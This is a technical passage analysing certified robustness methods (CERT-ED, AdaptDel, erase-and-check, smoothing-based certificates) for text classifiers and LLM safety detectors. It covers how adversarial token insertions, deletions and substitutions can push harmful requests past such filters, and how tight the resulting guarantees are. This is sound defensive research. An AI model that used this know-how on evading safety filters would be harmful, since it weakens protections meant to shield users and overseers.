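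For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa as the base model and deleted whole words. The table gives accuracy on unedited texts in per cent, followed by the median radius in words.

| Dataset | Average words | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 93.3 / 2 | 91.7 / 3 | 87.8 / 3 | 25.1 / 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 89.6 / 1 | 88.3 / 2 | 85.6 / 3 | 68.0 / 6 |
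| Spam emails | 228 | 97.8 / 3 | 97.8 / 6 | 97.8 / 10 | 84.2 / 25 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 98.9 / 3 | 98.3 / 6 | 96.1 / 10 | 86.9 / 19 |

As with masking, spam emails and unreliable news tolerate heavy noise much better than film reviews do. At a 99% deletion rate, a 38-word AG-News item keeps fewer than 0.4 words on average, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing among four topics.

CERT-ED covers insertions and deletions with little loss in certified radius compared with masking. At a rate of 90%, it matched RanMASK's median radii on IMDB, spam and unreliable news. Masking did better only on the short items of AG-News, with a median of 4 instead of 3. Deletion also runs faster because it shortens the input. Certifying one email took 3.3 seconds, compared with 13.9 seconds for RanMASK.

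### Counting the texts in the certified region

The same radius covers more texts in edit distance than in Hamming distance. In the earlier example of a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, a Hamming radius of 1 covers 999,981 texts, including the original. If no two neighbouring tokens are the same, an edit-distance radius of 1 adds 20 texts with one token missing and 1,049,980 with one token inserted, for a total of 2,049,981, about twice as many.

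Huang and colleagues compare the two kinds of certificate by certified cardinality, the number of texts in the certified region. They compute it exactly for Hamming distance, but for edit distance they use a lower bound that is usually about ten times too small. On spam emails at a 90% rate, the median certified cardinality was 10^37.5 for RanMASK and 10^38.7 for CERT-ED, although both had a median radius of 6.

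With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and texts of a few hundred words, allowing one more edit multiplies the count by a million or more. In the malware tests, a radius of 128 bytes around a 10-kilobyte file covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files. The count gives every text the same weight, although nearly all of them are nonsense that no attacker would send. It is useful for comparing certificates with different kinds of budget, but the radius is easier to relate to what an attacker has to do.

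### AdaptDel: a deletion rate that depends on length

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a 40-word text keeps four words on average, while a 900-word text keeps 90, probably far more than the base model needs. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues therefore raise the rate for longer texts:

ψ(x) = the larger of ψ_min and 1 − k / |x|,

where |x| is the length of the text. Above a certain length, the noise keeps k words on average however long the text is. With ψ_min = 0.9 and k = 23, the rate is 90% for texts of up to 230 words, 95% for 460 words and 97.5% for 920 words. The minimum rate protects short texts, whose radius would otherwise drop to 0.

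A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into bins by length and searches the training data for the best k in each bin. The search runs once per dataset and takes 8 to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The fixed-rate proof doesn't work for insertions and deletions because they change the text's length, which changes the deletion rate. Both texts still reduce to the common text once the noise has removed their other words, but the noise then deletes the common text's words at rate ψ in one case and at a different rate, ψ′, in the other. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on the common text's score at rate ψ′, given its score at rate ψ.

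This is a knapsack problem in which the items are deletion patterns. If the common text has n tokens, a pattern that keeps i of them has

- weight (1 − ψ)^i × ψ^(n − i), its probability at the clean text's rate
- value (1 − ψ′)^i × ψ′^(n − i), its probability at the attacked text's rate.

All C(n, i) patterns that keep i tokens have the same weight and value. Finding the worst-case model means choosing how many patterns of each kind it gets right. This is a bounded knapsack problem because each kind has a limited number of patterns. The total weight must reach the common text's score at rate ψ, and the total value should be as small as possible.

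The greedy rule applies again because the ratio of value to weight depends only on i. If the attacked text is longer, its deletion rate is higher or unchanged. At a higher rate, patterns that keep many tokens are rarer, so the worst-case model gets those patterns right first. If the attacked text is shorter, the order reverses.

For example, if the rate is 1 − 2 / |x|, a text of four tokens has a rate of 0.5. The attacker inserts one token, which raises the rate to 0.6. The common text is the whole original, and its clean score is 0.9.

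| Tokens kept | Patterns | Weight of each | Value of each | Patterns packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0256 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0384 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0625 | 0.0576 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0864 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1296 | 0 |

A score of 0.9 requires the weight of 14.4 patterns. The first three rows supply 11, so the remaining 3.4 must come from the patterns that keep one token. This is the critical size, at which the greedy rule runs out of weight before it has packed every pattern of that kind. Huang and colleagues round 3.4 down and pack three of these patterns, which brings the total value to 0.784. The noise must also delete the inserted token, which happens with probability 0.6, so the attacked score is at least 0.6 × 0.784, or about 0.47.

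Rounding down leaves the knapsack's total weight slightly below what the constraint requires. The bound is still valid because the packed patterns have the lowest total value of any set that reaches their weight, so the value of any set that meets the full requirement is at least as high. Rounding up would be unsafe in general, since a different combination of patterns might meet the requirement with a lower total value.

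The paper calls the bound "valid, though not necessarily tight", and the example shows why. A yes-or-no model can't get 14.4 patterns right, so it needs at least 15, and the 15 that add least to the attacked score bring it to 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, rounding down loses a certificate that the exact solution would give. In real texts a single pattern has a very small probability, and for a constant rate the paper puts the rounding loss at typically less than 10⁻⁷. The bound loses more by ignoring copies in which the attacker's tokens survive. It also lets the worst-case model answer differently on two patterns that leave the same words, which no deterministic model can do.

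The published formula also seems to give a weaker bound than it could. If the attack removes u tokens from the clean text, the common text's score at rate ψ is at least (p_A − 1 + ψ^u) / ψ^u, as in the fixed-rate proof. The formula packs only p_A − 1 + ψ^u and divides the result by ψ^u afterwards. Because packing starts with the patterns that add the least value per unit of probability, this order makes the bound lower whenever the two rates differ. The certificates remain valid, but dividing before packing would make some of them stronger.

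The bound depends only on the clean score, the two lengths and the length of the common text. To certify a radius, the program therefore checks each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to that radius, or 66 combinations for a radius of 10. If the deletion rate depended on the wording as well as the length, the program would have to evaluate the bound for every text within the budget. The printed algorithm returns the first radius that fails, but it should return the one before, as the accompanying text says.

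### What the 30 orders of magnitude measure

Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, IMDB reviews, spam emails and unreliable news, again with RoBERTa as the base model. The table gives accuracy on unedited texts in per cent, followed by the mean certified radius in words, with misclassified texts counted as 0.

| Dataset | No smoothing | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
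|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3 | 58.6 / 0.75 | 57.0 / 0.99 | 56.2 / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5 | 88.3 / 2.35 | 88.0 / 2.86 | 88.1 / 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 98.0 | 97.8 / 5.03 | 97.7 / 6.25 | 96.9 / 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2 | 98.2 / 4.94 | 97.9 / 5.65 | 95.1 / 10.69 |

AdaptDel raised the mean certified radius by 14% to 32% on all four datasets. On Yelp and IMDB, most of the gain came from the longest quarter of the texts. Certified accuracy on Yelp was below 50% even for a single edit with every method tested.

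The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts in the median certified region. On spam emails, this number rose from 10^38.7 with CERT-ED to 10^72.7 with AdaptDel+, which means that AdaptDel+ has a certified accuracy of at least 50% for regions of 10^72.7 texts. The mean radius on the same emails rose from 5 words to 12. Each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by a million or more, so a few more edits are enough to explain the whole increase. On IMDB, the median region was slightly smaller under AdaptDel+ than under CERT-ED.

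Even the gain on spam emails over a fixed 90% deletion rate probably comes more from deleting more words than from adapting the rate. In the earlier tests of CERT-ED, raising the fixed rate from 90% to 95% increased the median certified region for these emails from 10^38.7 to 10^67.0, with no loss of accuracy. Compared with the fixed 95% rate, AdaptDel+ enlarges the region by about six orders of magnitude, or roughly one edit, and loses 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

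### Erase-and-check

If the attacker can only insert tokens, the defender can try to undo the attack. Kumar and colleagues do this in erase-and-check, the certified safety detector built on Llama 2. The procedure separately erases each set of up to d tokens that the attacker might have added, then runs a safety filter on each result and on the full prompt. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

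Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to it. One of the erasures removes exactly those tokens and leaves P, which the filter flags. The attacked prompt therefore always counts as harmful, whichever tokens the attacker chose, and this guarantee requires no noise, threshold or knapsack bound.

Across a set of harmful prompts, the procedure is guaranteed to detect at least as large a share under attack as the filter detects without an attack. The team could therefore find the certified accuracy by running the filter on clean harmful prompts alone. The 92% for Llama 2 comes from 520 such prompts. DistilBERT, a small language model that the team trained for the task, flagged all of its 120 test prompts. These figures hold for every d, because a larger limit changes only the amount of computation.

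The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. The last column of the table assumes d = 20 and a 40-token prompt, including any added tokens.

| Permitted insertions | Number of checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the prompt | d + 1 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | at most n × d + 1 | 611 |
| Scattered tokens | grows as n^d | about 619 billion |

The number in the one-block example is below n × d + 1 = 801 because a block can't extend past the end of the prompt. For scattered tokens, the procedure is practical only for very small limits. Even with the fast DistilBERT filter, the average time per safe prompt rose from 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the erasures. This still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in their tests, but it loses the guarantee because it may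 skip the erasure that removes exactly the inserted tokens.

More checks also mean more false alarms, since a single flagged erasure rejects a safe prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each text with an independent probability of 0.1%, it would reject 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and 46% after 611. Errors on variants of the same prompt are not independent, and the measured rejection rates were much lower. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When blocks were erased anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and the team stopped at a limit of 12 tokens. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% at a limit of 30, probably because its training data included safe prompts with parts erased.

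Erase-and-check would raise some false alarms even with a perfect filter. For example, erasing the first word of "Don't explain how to pick a lock" leaves a request that a strict filter should flag, so erase-and-check rejects the original too.

Erase-and-check can tolerate far more insertions than deletion noise with a majority vote can. At ψ = 0.9, the noise removes all 20 inserted tokens in only 12% of copies, too few for a majority, whereas erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one of the texts it checks is flagged. But erase-and-check gives no guarantee if the attacker also deletes or replaces a word of the harmful request, because erasing tokens can't then restore the original.

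### Text-CRS and the cost of moving words

*Text-CRS*, a 2024 framework by Zhang and colleagues, also offers certificates for inserting and deleting words, but it measures the attack differently. It represents a text as a fixed-length array of word embeddings, with padding at the end if the text is short. Its certificates limit both the total number of places by which words move and the change to the embeddings. For deletions, that change is the number of embeddings that differ from the originals, and for insertions it is their total distance from the originals.

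Huang and colleagues argue in *CERT-ED* that this isn't a certificate for edit distance. Deleting "you've" from the six-word review line moves each of the other five words one place forward in the Text-CRS array and moves the deleted word five places to the end, where it becomes padding. The total movement is 10, but the noise that Text-CRS uses for word order can certify a total movement of at most n for an array of n words (here, 6), even with a perfect clean score.

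Deleting the first of n words causes a movement of 2(n − 1), which exceeds n when n is above 2. The certificate therefore can't cover every possible one-word deletion, and its radius in edit distance is 0. The radius for insertions is also 0, because the largest distance between two word embeddings is greater than the embedding change that Text-CRS certifies, so some inserted words always fall outside the certificate.

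The team therefore left Text-CRS out of its comparisons. But its calculation for deletions assumes that the text fills the whole array. With padding at the end, a deleted word moves a shorter distance, so Text-CRS may do better on short texts in a long array. Even in a full array, Text-CRS can certify some deletions, such as those near the end of the text, where few words have to move.

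## Estimating the score and setting the threshold on a real model

A certificate needs a clean score and a threshold, and the knapsack calculation supplies neither. The clean score has to come from running the model on noisy copies, and the threshold from tests on harmless text. Chen and colleagues worked out both for detectors of harmful requests. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful ones. Each detector was a general language model instructed to judge a request without answering it, reply only "safe" or "unsafe", and choose "safe" in unclear cases. The models were Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024.

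The procedure for one request has five steps:

1. Make a noisy copy by masking or replacing each token with probability β = 0.1.
2. Run a denoiser, here a diffusion language model, to restore the original text.
3. Run the detector on the restored text and record its answer.
4. Repeat this for a million copies, count the "unsafe" answers and convert the count into a lower confidence bound on the clean score.
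5. Use that bound as p_A and find the largest number of edits for which the worst-case score is at least τ.

If the detector answers "unsafe" on 995,000 of the million copies, the lower bound at 99% confidence is 0.99483. For masking noise and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the radius formula then gives 2.28, so the certified radius is 2.

### From a count to a lower bound

A defender who treats the observed share of "unsafe" answers as the clean score can issue certificates that the bound doesn't support. At β = 0.1, certifying two edits requires a clean score of at least 0.990046. A detector with a true clean score of 0.9899 falls just short, but in a sample of 10,000 copies, its observed share would reach the required value about 45% of the time.

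The Clopper-Pearson method (1934) limits this risk to a chosen level, here 1%. For k "unsafe" answers from n copies, the lower bound L is the clean score at which the probability of k or more such answers is 1%. If the true score is below L, a count that high is even less likely, so L exceeds the true score in at most 1% of runs. Most statistical software can compute L as the 1% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

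When all n answers are "unsafe", the lower bound L on the clean score solves Lⁿ = 0.01, so L = 0.01^(1/n). L is only 0.955 for n = 100 and rises to 0.999995 for n = 1,000,000.

Chen and colleagues proved that an estimate of p_A that is too low can only shorten the radius, so L can replace p_A in the knapsack bound. A one-sided interval is enough because the certificate can be wrong only if L is higher than p_A, which has a probability of at most 1%.

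### Certified radii on AdvBench

The table gives the average certified radius over the 50 requests.

| Noise and unit | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Replacement, tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Replacement, characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The character radii are larger, but each edit is smaller. Swapping a four-letter word for another with no letters in common takes four character edits but usually only one token edit, so a radius of 1 token usually covers the swap and a radius of 3 characters doesn't.

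More noise made the token radii smaller. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B:

| Noise rate β | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Replacement | 1.54 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |

On these short requests, a few words carry the harmful meaning, so raising β lowers the actual clean score by more than it lowers the required score. If a single word makes a request harmful and the denoiser does not guess it, the detector can flag only the copies in which that word survives, so the clean score is at most 1 − β. Certifying the request against one edit requires a clean score of 1 − β + τ, so it cannot be certified at any noise rate.

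The choice of denoiser matters at least as much. When Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with Vicuna-7B or Llama-3-8B, prompted with a written instruction, the average radius of the Llama-3-8B detector fell to 0. Vicuna often repeated its instructions, and Llama-3 sometimes returned nothing useful. With GPT-4o as the denoiser, the average was 2.76 for masking noise but only 1.42 for replacement noise.

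The figure of 2.76 needs some caution because GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even when the words that made it harmful are gone. The worked example in its instructions may encourage this, since it completes a masked sentence as a request about making a bomb. A denoiser with that tendency could also turn masked copies of harmless prompts into harmful ones, so anyone who changes the denoiser should recalibrate the threshold.

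### Calibrating the threshold

Masking noise can't support a majority vote at β = 0.1, so the threshold has to be much lower than 0.5, but harmless prompts must still score below it.

Chen and colleagues set it with harmless prompts from MTBench, a collection of test questions for chatbots. They ran the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. When it flagged none of them, the one-sided 99% upper bound on that prompt's score was

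1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵,

and they used this value as τ in every certificate.

So for each such prompt there is 99% confidence that the true score is no higher than τ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is little evidence about the false-positive rate on other prompts. They chose the threshold on the same prompts that they tested, and the confidence level applies to each prompt separately. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 80 new harmless prompts, the 99% upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 5.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 4,600 prompts without a false alarm.

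Such a low threshold also requires the detector to check many noisy copies of each prompt. After a worst-case attack within the radius, the detector may flag only one noisy copy in about 22,000. Checking 1,000 copies of each incoming prompt would then produce no flags 95% of the time. Checking 100,000 copies and rejecting the prompt after any flag reduces the miss rate to 1%, but it can also reject harmless prompts. A harmless prompt with a true score of 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of producing no flags during calibration, and then a 63% chance of rejection each time someone sends it.

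Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold for their certificates on images with text, and call it very conservative. I think this is misleading, because a lower threshold makes a certificate easier to obtain. When they attacked their own system within the certified budget, the share of noisy copies labelled safe averaged about 74%. The certificate held because it fails only above 99.995%, but a majority vote would have let a prompt with a 74% share through.

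### The ceiling set by sampling and threshold

The number of copies and the threshold together limit the radius, however good the detector is. With a million detections out of a million, the lower bound on p_A is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ below 1. For masking noise, d edits require

β^d ≥ 1 − p_A + τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ + 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

At β = 0.1, the ceiling is 4 tokens, because four edits give 10⁻⁴, which is enough, and five give 10⁻⁵, which is too small. At β = 0.25, the ceiling is 7 tokens, because seven edits give 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is enough, and eight give 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is too small. Replacement noise has the same ceilings with the 50,257-token vocabulary used in these experiments.

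| Copies, all flagged | Lower bound on p_A | Ceiling, β = 0.1 | Ceiling, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99953 | 3 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999995 | 4 | 7 |
| No limit, masking | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Beyond a million copies, the ceiling can be raised only by lowering the threshold. Certifying five edits at β = 0.1 with a million copies would require a τ of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. Calibrating that value in the same way would take about 850,000 copies of each harmless prompt, with none of them flagged.

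Certificates disappear quickly as the threshold rises. Chen and colleagues recomputed the average radius at β = 0.1 for 150 request-detector pairs, covering Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o. The ceilings in the table follow from the condition above.

| Threshold τ | Ceiling | Average radius, masking | Average radius, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
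| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At τ = 0.1, one edit would require a masking score of exactly 1, which no sample can prove.

The masking column also shows that the radii are uneven, with hardly any close to the average of 1.64 at the published threshold. At τ = 0.01 a radius can only be 0 or 1, so an average of 0.89 means that 89% of the pairs withstand one edit. The average rises by about 0.25 each time the ceiling rises by one, so roughly a quarter of the pairs withstand two edits, and nearly all of those withstand four. This means that at the published threshold about a quarter of the pairs have a radius of 4, nearly two thirds have a radius of 1 and about a tenth have a radius of 0.

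### Certificates from 2026

Newer certificates still cover fairly small open models. Delattre and colleagues certified LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for images with text, using 10,000 copies per input and replacement noise at β = 0.25. Against token substitutions, the average radius was 1.02 when they smoothed only the text and 0.33 for the joint certificate, which also allows for changes to the image. These averages cover only the 100 of 400 examples for which at least one method certified something, so the averages over all 400 would be lower. They say the radii are small because changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

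*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger radii for Llama-3-8B. The method hides a fixed share of a prompt's tokens from the model and takes a majority vote over 100,000 copies, at 99.9% confidence. With 70% of the tokens visible, the reported average certified radius is 14.6 tokens.

The ceiling calculation rules this out. If 70% of the tokens are visible, a single edited token is hidden in only 30% of the copies, so even a perfect clean score guarantees only 0.3 after one edit. A majority vote needs more than 0.5, so the correct radius is 0 for every prompt.

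The error is in the paper's main inequality. Let q be the probability that all edited tokens are hidden. The proof correctly shows that the leading class must lead by more than 2(1 − q), but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2q. With two classes, the printed condition is p_A > 1 − q, which only keeps the attacked score above 0. Even this weaker condition can't produce the published average. With 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p_A is at least 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ below 1, while q is at most 0.3⁸, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, for eight edits, so no prompt could have a radius above 7.

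### What a certificate costs

Running the model takes nearly all of the computing time. Chen and colleagues needed 50 million noisy copies for one detector and one type of noise, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours. Delattre and colleagues report about 44 seconds per input for a text-only certificate with 10,000 copies on one H100, and less than a second for the certificate calculation. At that speed, a million copies would take more than an hour per input.

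Many of those runs may be unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues kept the observed detection rates and recalculated the bounds for 100,000 copies, the average radii didn't change. With 10,000 copies, the average radius for masking noise fell from 1.64 to 1.39. Raising τ to 0.0001 caused the same fall, as expected, because both changes lower the ceiling from 4 to 3.

With masking noise, a defender can score short prompts exactly instead of sampling. A 15-token prompt has only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 masked copies. The defender can run the model on every copy and weight each answer by that copy's probability. This gives the exact clean score, with no confidence level, in about 3% of the runs needed for a million samples. Exact scoring takes fewer runs than a million samples for prompts of up to 19 tokens. It requires the denoiser and detector to give a fixed answer for each copy.

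Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 copies of each takes more than 1,500 processor-hours. *RRISE* (2026) tries to avoid most of this sampling by training a second network to predict the smoothed scores. A one-time conformal calibration then turns the predictions into radii with a stated level of confidence. Conformal calibration normally gives a guarantee that holds on average over inputs similar to the calibration data, whereas a Clopper-Pearson bound applies to the individual input.

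### Conditions for the confidence level

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that each answer is an independent draw with the same probability of "unsafe". *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a counterexample, a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that. A certificate based on calls from one period would not hold in the other.

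A hosted model can fail in the same way if the provider updates it. If the update happens during sampling, the count mixes answers from two models, and a certificate for the old version doesn't apply to the new one. The operator therefore has to keep the model version, instructions, denoiser and sampling settings the same during and after certification.

Caching can also break independence. At β = 0.1, the noise leaves a 15-token prompt unchanged in about 21% of copies. If the detector samples its answers and the provider caches the first one, the same random answer is counted for every unchanged copy. With a deterministic detector, caching is harmless and saves money.

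*CluCERT* deliberately departs from independent sampling. It groups the noisy copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and applies the Clopper-Pearson method to the answers within it. Suppose a model answers correctly on 600 of 1,000 copies, and the largest group contains 550 of those and 50 others. The share of correct answers rises from 60% to 92%, although the smoothed score over all copies is still about 60%. Whether a copy counts depends on the other copies in the batch, so neither the confidence bound nor the knapsack bound applies without a further proof.

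The number of copies must not depend on the results, because someone who keeps sampling until the bound passes will issue false certificates more than 1% of the time. For stopping early, Delattre and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid at every sample size. Choosing the noise rate that gives the best radius on a prompt causes a similar problem unless the final estimate uses fresh copies.

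The 99% confidence also applies to each input separately. Across 50 independent prompts, the chance that at least one lower bound is too high can reach 39%. For all 50 bounds to hold together with 99% confidence, each would need 99.98% confidence. With a million copies, this stricter level barely lowers the bound. If the detector flags all of them, the bound is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ below 1 instead of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the ceilings remain 4 and 7.

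Rounding errors can make a certificate wrong even when the statistics are correct. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that subtracts a fixed number a from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always does. On a computer, the check succeeds for practically all noisy copies of a but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With a = 0.82, standard Gaussian smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a, even though the decision is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away. They extended the method to images and obtained 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, each of which had a successful attack within distance 1. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates as the standard one.

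Text noise avoids this failure because it swaps whole tokens, which involves no rounding. Calculating the radius still does, and a logarithm rounded slightly too high can make the radius one edit too large. A program should therefore round p_A down and check the final radius by substituting it into the worst-case bound.

The random numbers need checking too. If eight processors start from the same seed, they produce the same copies, so a million samples contain only 125,000 independent ones. If every copy is flagged and β = 0.25, the program would report a radius of 7, but the independent samples support only 6.

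## What it means for a bound to be tight

Tightness describes how well a bound uses the information the defender has, so a tight bound can still be far below the model's true score. For example, a detector that flags every text as harmful keeps a smoothed score of 1 whatever the attacker does, but its masking bound after three edits at β = 0.25 is only 0.25³, or about 0.016. Chen and colleagues correctly call this bound tight.

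Fix the noise, the clean text x and the number of edits. A lower bound on the attacked score is black-box tight if, for every clean score p_A, there is a function h with outputs between 0 and 1 and an attacked text x′ within the budget such that

Σ h(z) p(z|x) = p_A and Σ h(z) p(z|x′) = the bound.

A defender who knows only p_A can't rule out that the real model is h, so no method can guarantee a higher score from p_A alone. The greedy rule constructs h while computing the bound, so the bound is always tight. Delattre and colleagues call it the tightest bound the Neyman-Pearson relaxation can give.

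A tight bound on the score doesn't always give a tight radius. Lee and colleagues compare the score with 0.5, which can miss valid certificates when there are more than two classes.

### The worst-case function for masking noise

Suppose the attacker replaces three words, β is 0.25 and the clean score is 0.99. The worst-case function then treats three groups of noisy copies as follows.

| The noisy copy | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Output |
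|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an original word at an edited position | 0.9844 | 0 | 1 |
| Hides all three edited positions | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.36 |
| Shows one of the attacker's words | 0 | 0.9844 | 0 |

The output of 0.36 comes from the formula (p_A − 1 + β^d) / β^d, which makes the clean score exactly p_A. The attacked score is 0.36 × 0.0156 = 0.0056. If p_A is below 1 − β^d, the function outputs p_A / (1 − β^d) on the first group and 0 on the others, so the attacked score is 0.

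This function answers correctly mainly when an edited position still shows its original word, and it fails whenever any of the attacker's words is visible. Most trained models are probably less fragile. Zeng and colleagues report that showing only some of the replaced words often fails to fool a classifier, and that masking a few words of an attacked text often restores the correct answer. In the example, 14% of the attacked copies show exactly one of the attacker's three words. If the detector still flagged half of those, its attacked score would be at least 0.07, more than ten times the bound.

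An accurate detector behaves much more like the worst-case function when the edit changes the meaning. Suppose an attacker changes "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network". The detector flags the copies that show "hack" and passes those that show "log", as the worst-case function does. The bound is therefore pessimistic mainly for edits that keep the harmful meaning.

### Four gaps

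For a given text, the following order holds, with the first step subject to the confidence level:

radius from the sampled score ≤ radius from the exact score ≤ true radius ≤ edits in the smallest successful attack − 1.

The first two quantities differ because of sampling error. In Chen and colleagues' tests with masking, using 10,000 copies instead of a million lowered the average bound on the clean score by only about 0.003, but that was enough to shorten some radii.

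The step from the exact score to the true radius loses robustness because the bound must hold for every function with the same clean score. More samples or a better solver can't reduce this loss, which can be almost total, as with the detector that flags everything. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves a similar result for images with noise drawn uniformly from a ball. It describes a family of classifiers for which the certificate's shortfall ranges from 0 to a value that approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

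The last step depends on the strength of the attack. Attack-based estimates are near zero for the deterministic defences that Chen and colleagues tested, and loose for the randomized ones. The time allowed for an attack can also affect a comparison. When Huang and colleagues attacked RanMASK and CERT-ED with a ten-minute limit, most runs of two attacks on RanMASK timed out. They say this partly explains why RanMASK appeared more robust than CERT-ED, which runs faster.

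A fourth gap is between the certified radius and the number of edits needed to change the text's meaning. This number has no fixed place in the order above, because an overcautious detector may keep flagging a request after edits have made it harmless, and a weak one may stop flagging it while it is still clearly harmful.

### The Human Bound and the Bayesian Bound

Chen and colleagues estimate where the meaning changes using K, the smallest number of token positions whose information an attacker must remove to eliminate a request's unsafe meaning. Because K edits can make the request harmless, the unsafe meaning can survive every possible edit only up to a radius of K − 1. They call this limit the Human Bound.

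The paper's example is a request that is unsafe only if it contains both a harmful action and a target, and the paper gives K = 2 for it. By the paper's own definition, K should be 1, because removing either part makes the request safe. K = 2 fits a request in which either of two parts reveals the harm on its own. An annotator who followed the example instead of the definition would set K too high.

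The paper's authors did the annotation themselves, giving each of the 50 AdvBench prompts one value of K. They collected no second set of annotations, so we don't know how much other people would disagree. Their average Human Bound is 2.12 tokens, compared with certified averages for GPT-4o of 2.00 under masking noise and 2.02 under replacement noise. These averages are close, but most individual radii under masking are 1 or 4, so the human and certified values may not match on individual prompts.

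The Human Bound limits a detector's certificate only if the detector's labels match human judgement on every text within the radius. With GPT-4o as the denoiser, the average certified radius is 2.76, which exceeds the Human Bound. This is possible because GPT-4o can restore a harmful meaning after the critical words are gone.

The Bayesian Bound adds the effect of the noise. With probability β^K, the noise hides or replaces all K critical tokens. If the detector can't flag those copies, then

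p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

Putting this maximum clean score into the certificate gives the largest radius the prompt allows. For masking noise, the condition is β^d ≥ β^K + τ, so d can't exceed K − 1. With K = 3, β = 0.25 and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the bound is 2, the same as the Human Bound. With K = 12, it is 7 instead of 11, because 0.25⁸ is below the threshold.

### What happened when prompts were repeated

AdvBench requests are short, so Chen and colleagues made longer ones by repeating each request up to five times. The table gives average radii for the Llama-3-8B detector. The last column gives the highest radius possible with a million copies and this threshold.

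| Noise or bound | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 3 repetitions | 5 repetitions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, β = 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.70 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 4 |
| Masking, β = 0.25 | 1.44 | 4.20 | 5.90 | 6.84 | 7 |
| Replacement, β = 0.1 | 1.54 | 3.22 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4 |
| Replacement, β = 0.25 | 1.06 | 3.26 | 5.34 | 6.62 | 7 |
| Human Bound | 2.12 | 5.24 | 8.36 | 14.60 | – |
| Bayesian Bound, β = 0.25 | 2.10 | 4.54 | 6.16 | 7.96 | – |

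At five repetitions, the certificates cover fewer than half of the 14.60 tokens in the Human Bound. Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap to noise that ignores the content of the text. They argue that the longer a request gets, the more likely the noise is to remove the information that identifies the harm.

The paper's own formula, however, implies that repeating a request protects its critical information, because one surviving copy of the request is enough. For a request with K = 3, the noise at β = 0.25 removes all the critical information with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. Five repetitions raise K to 15, and the probability falls to about one in a billion.

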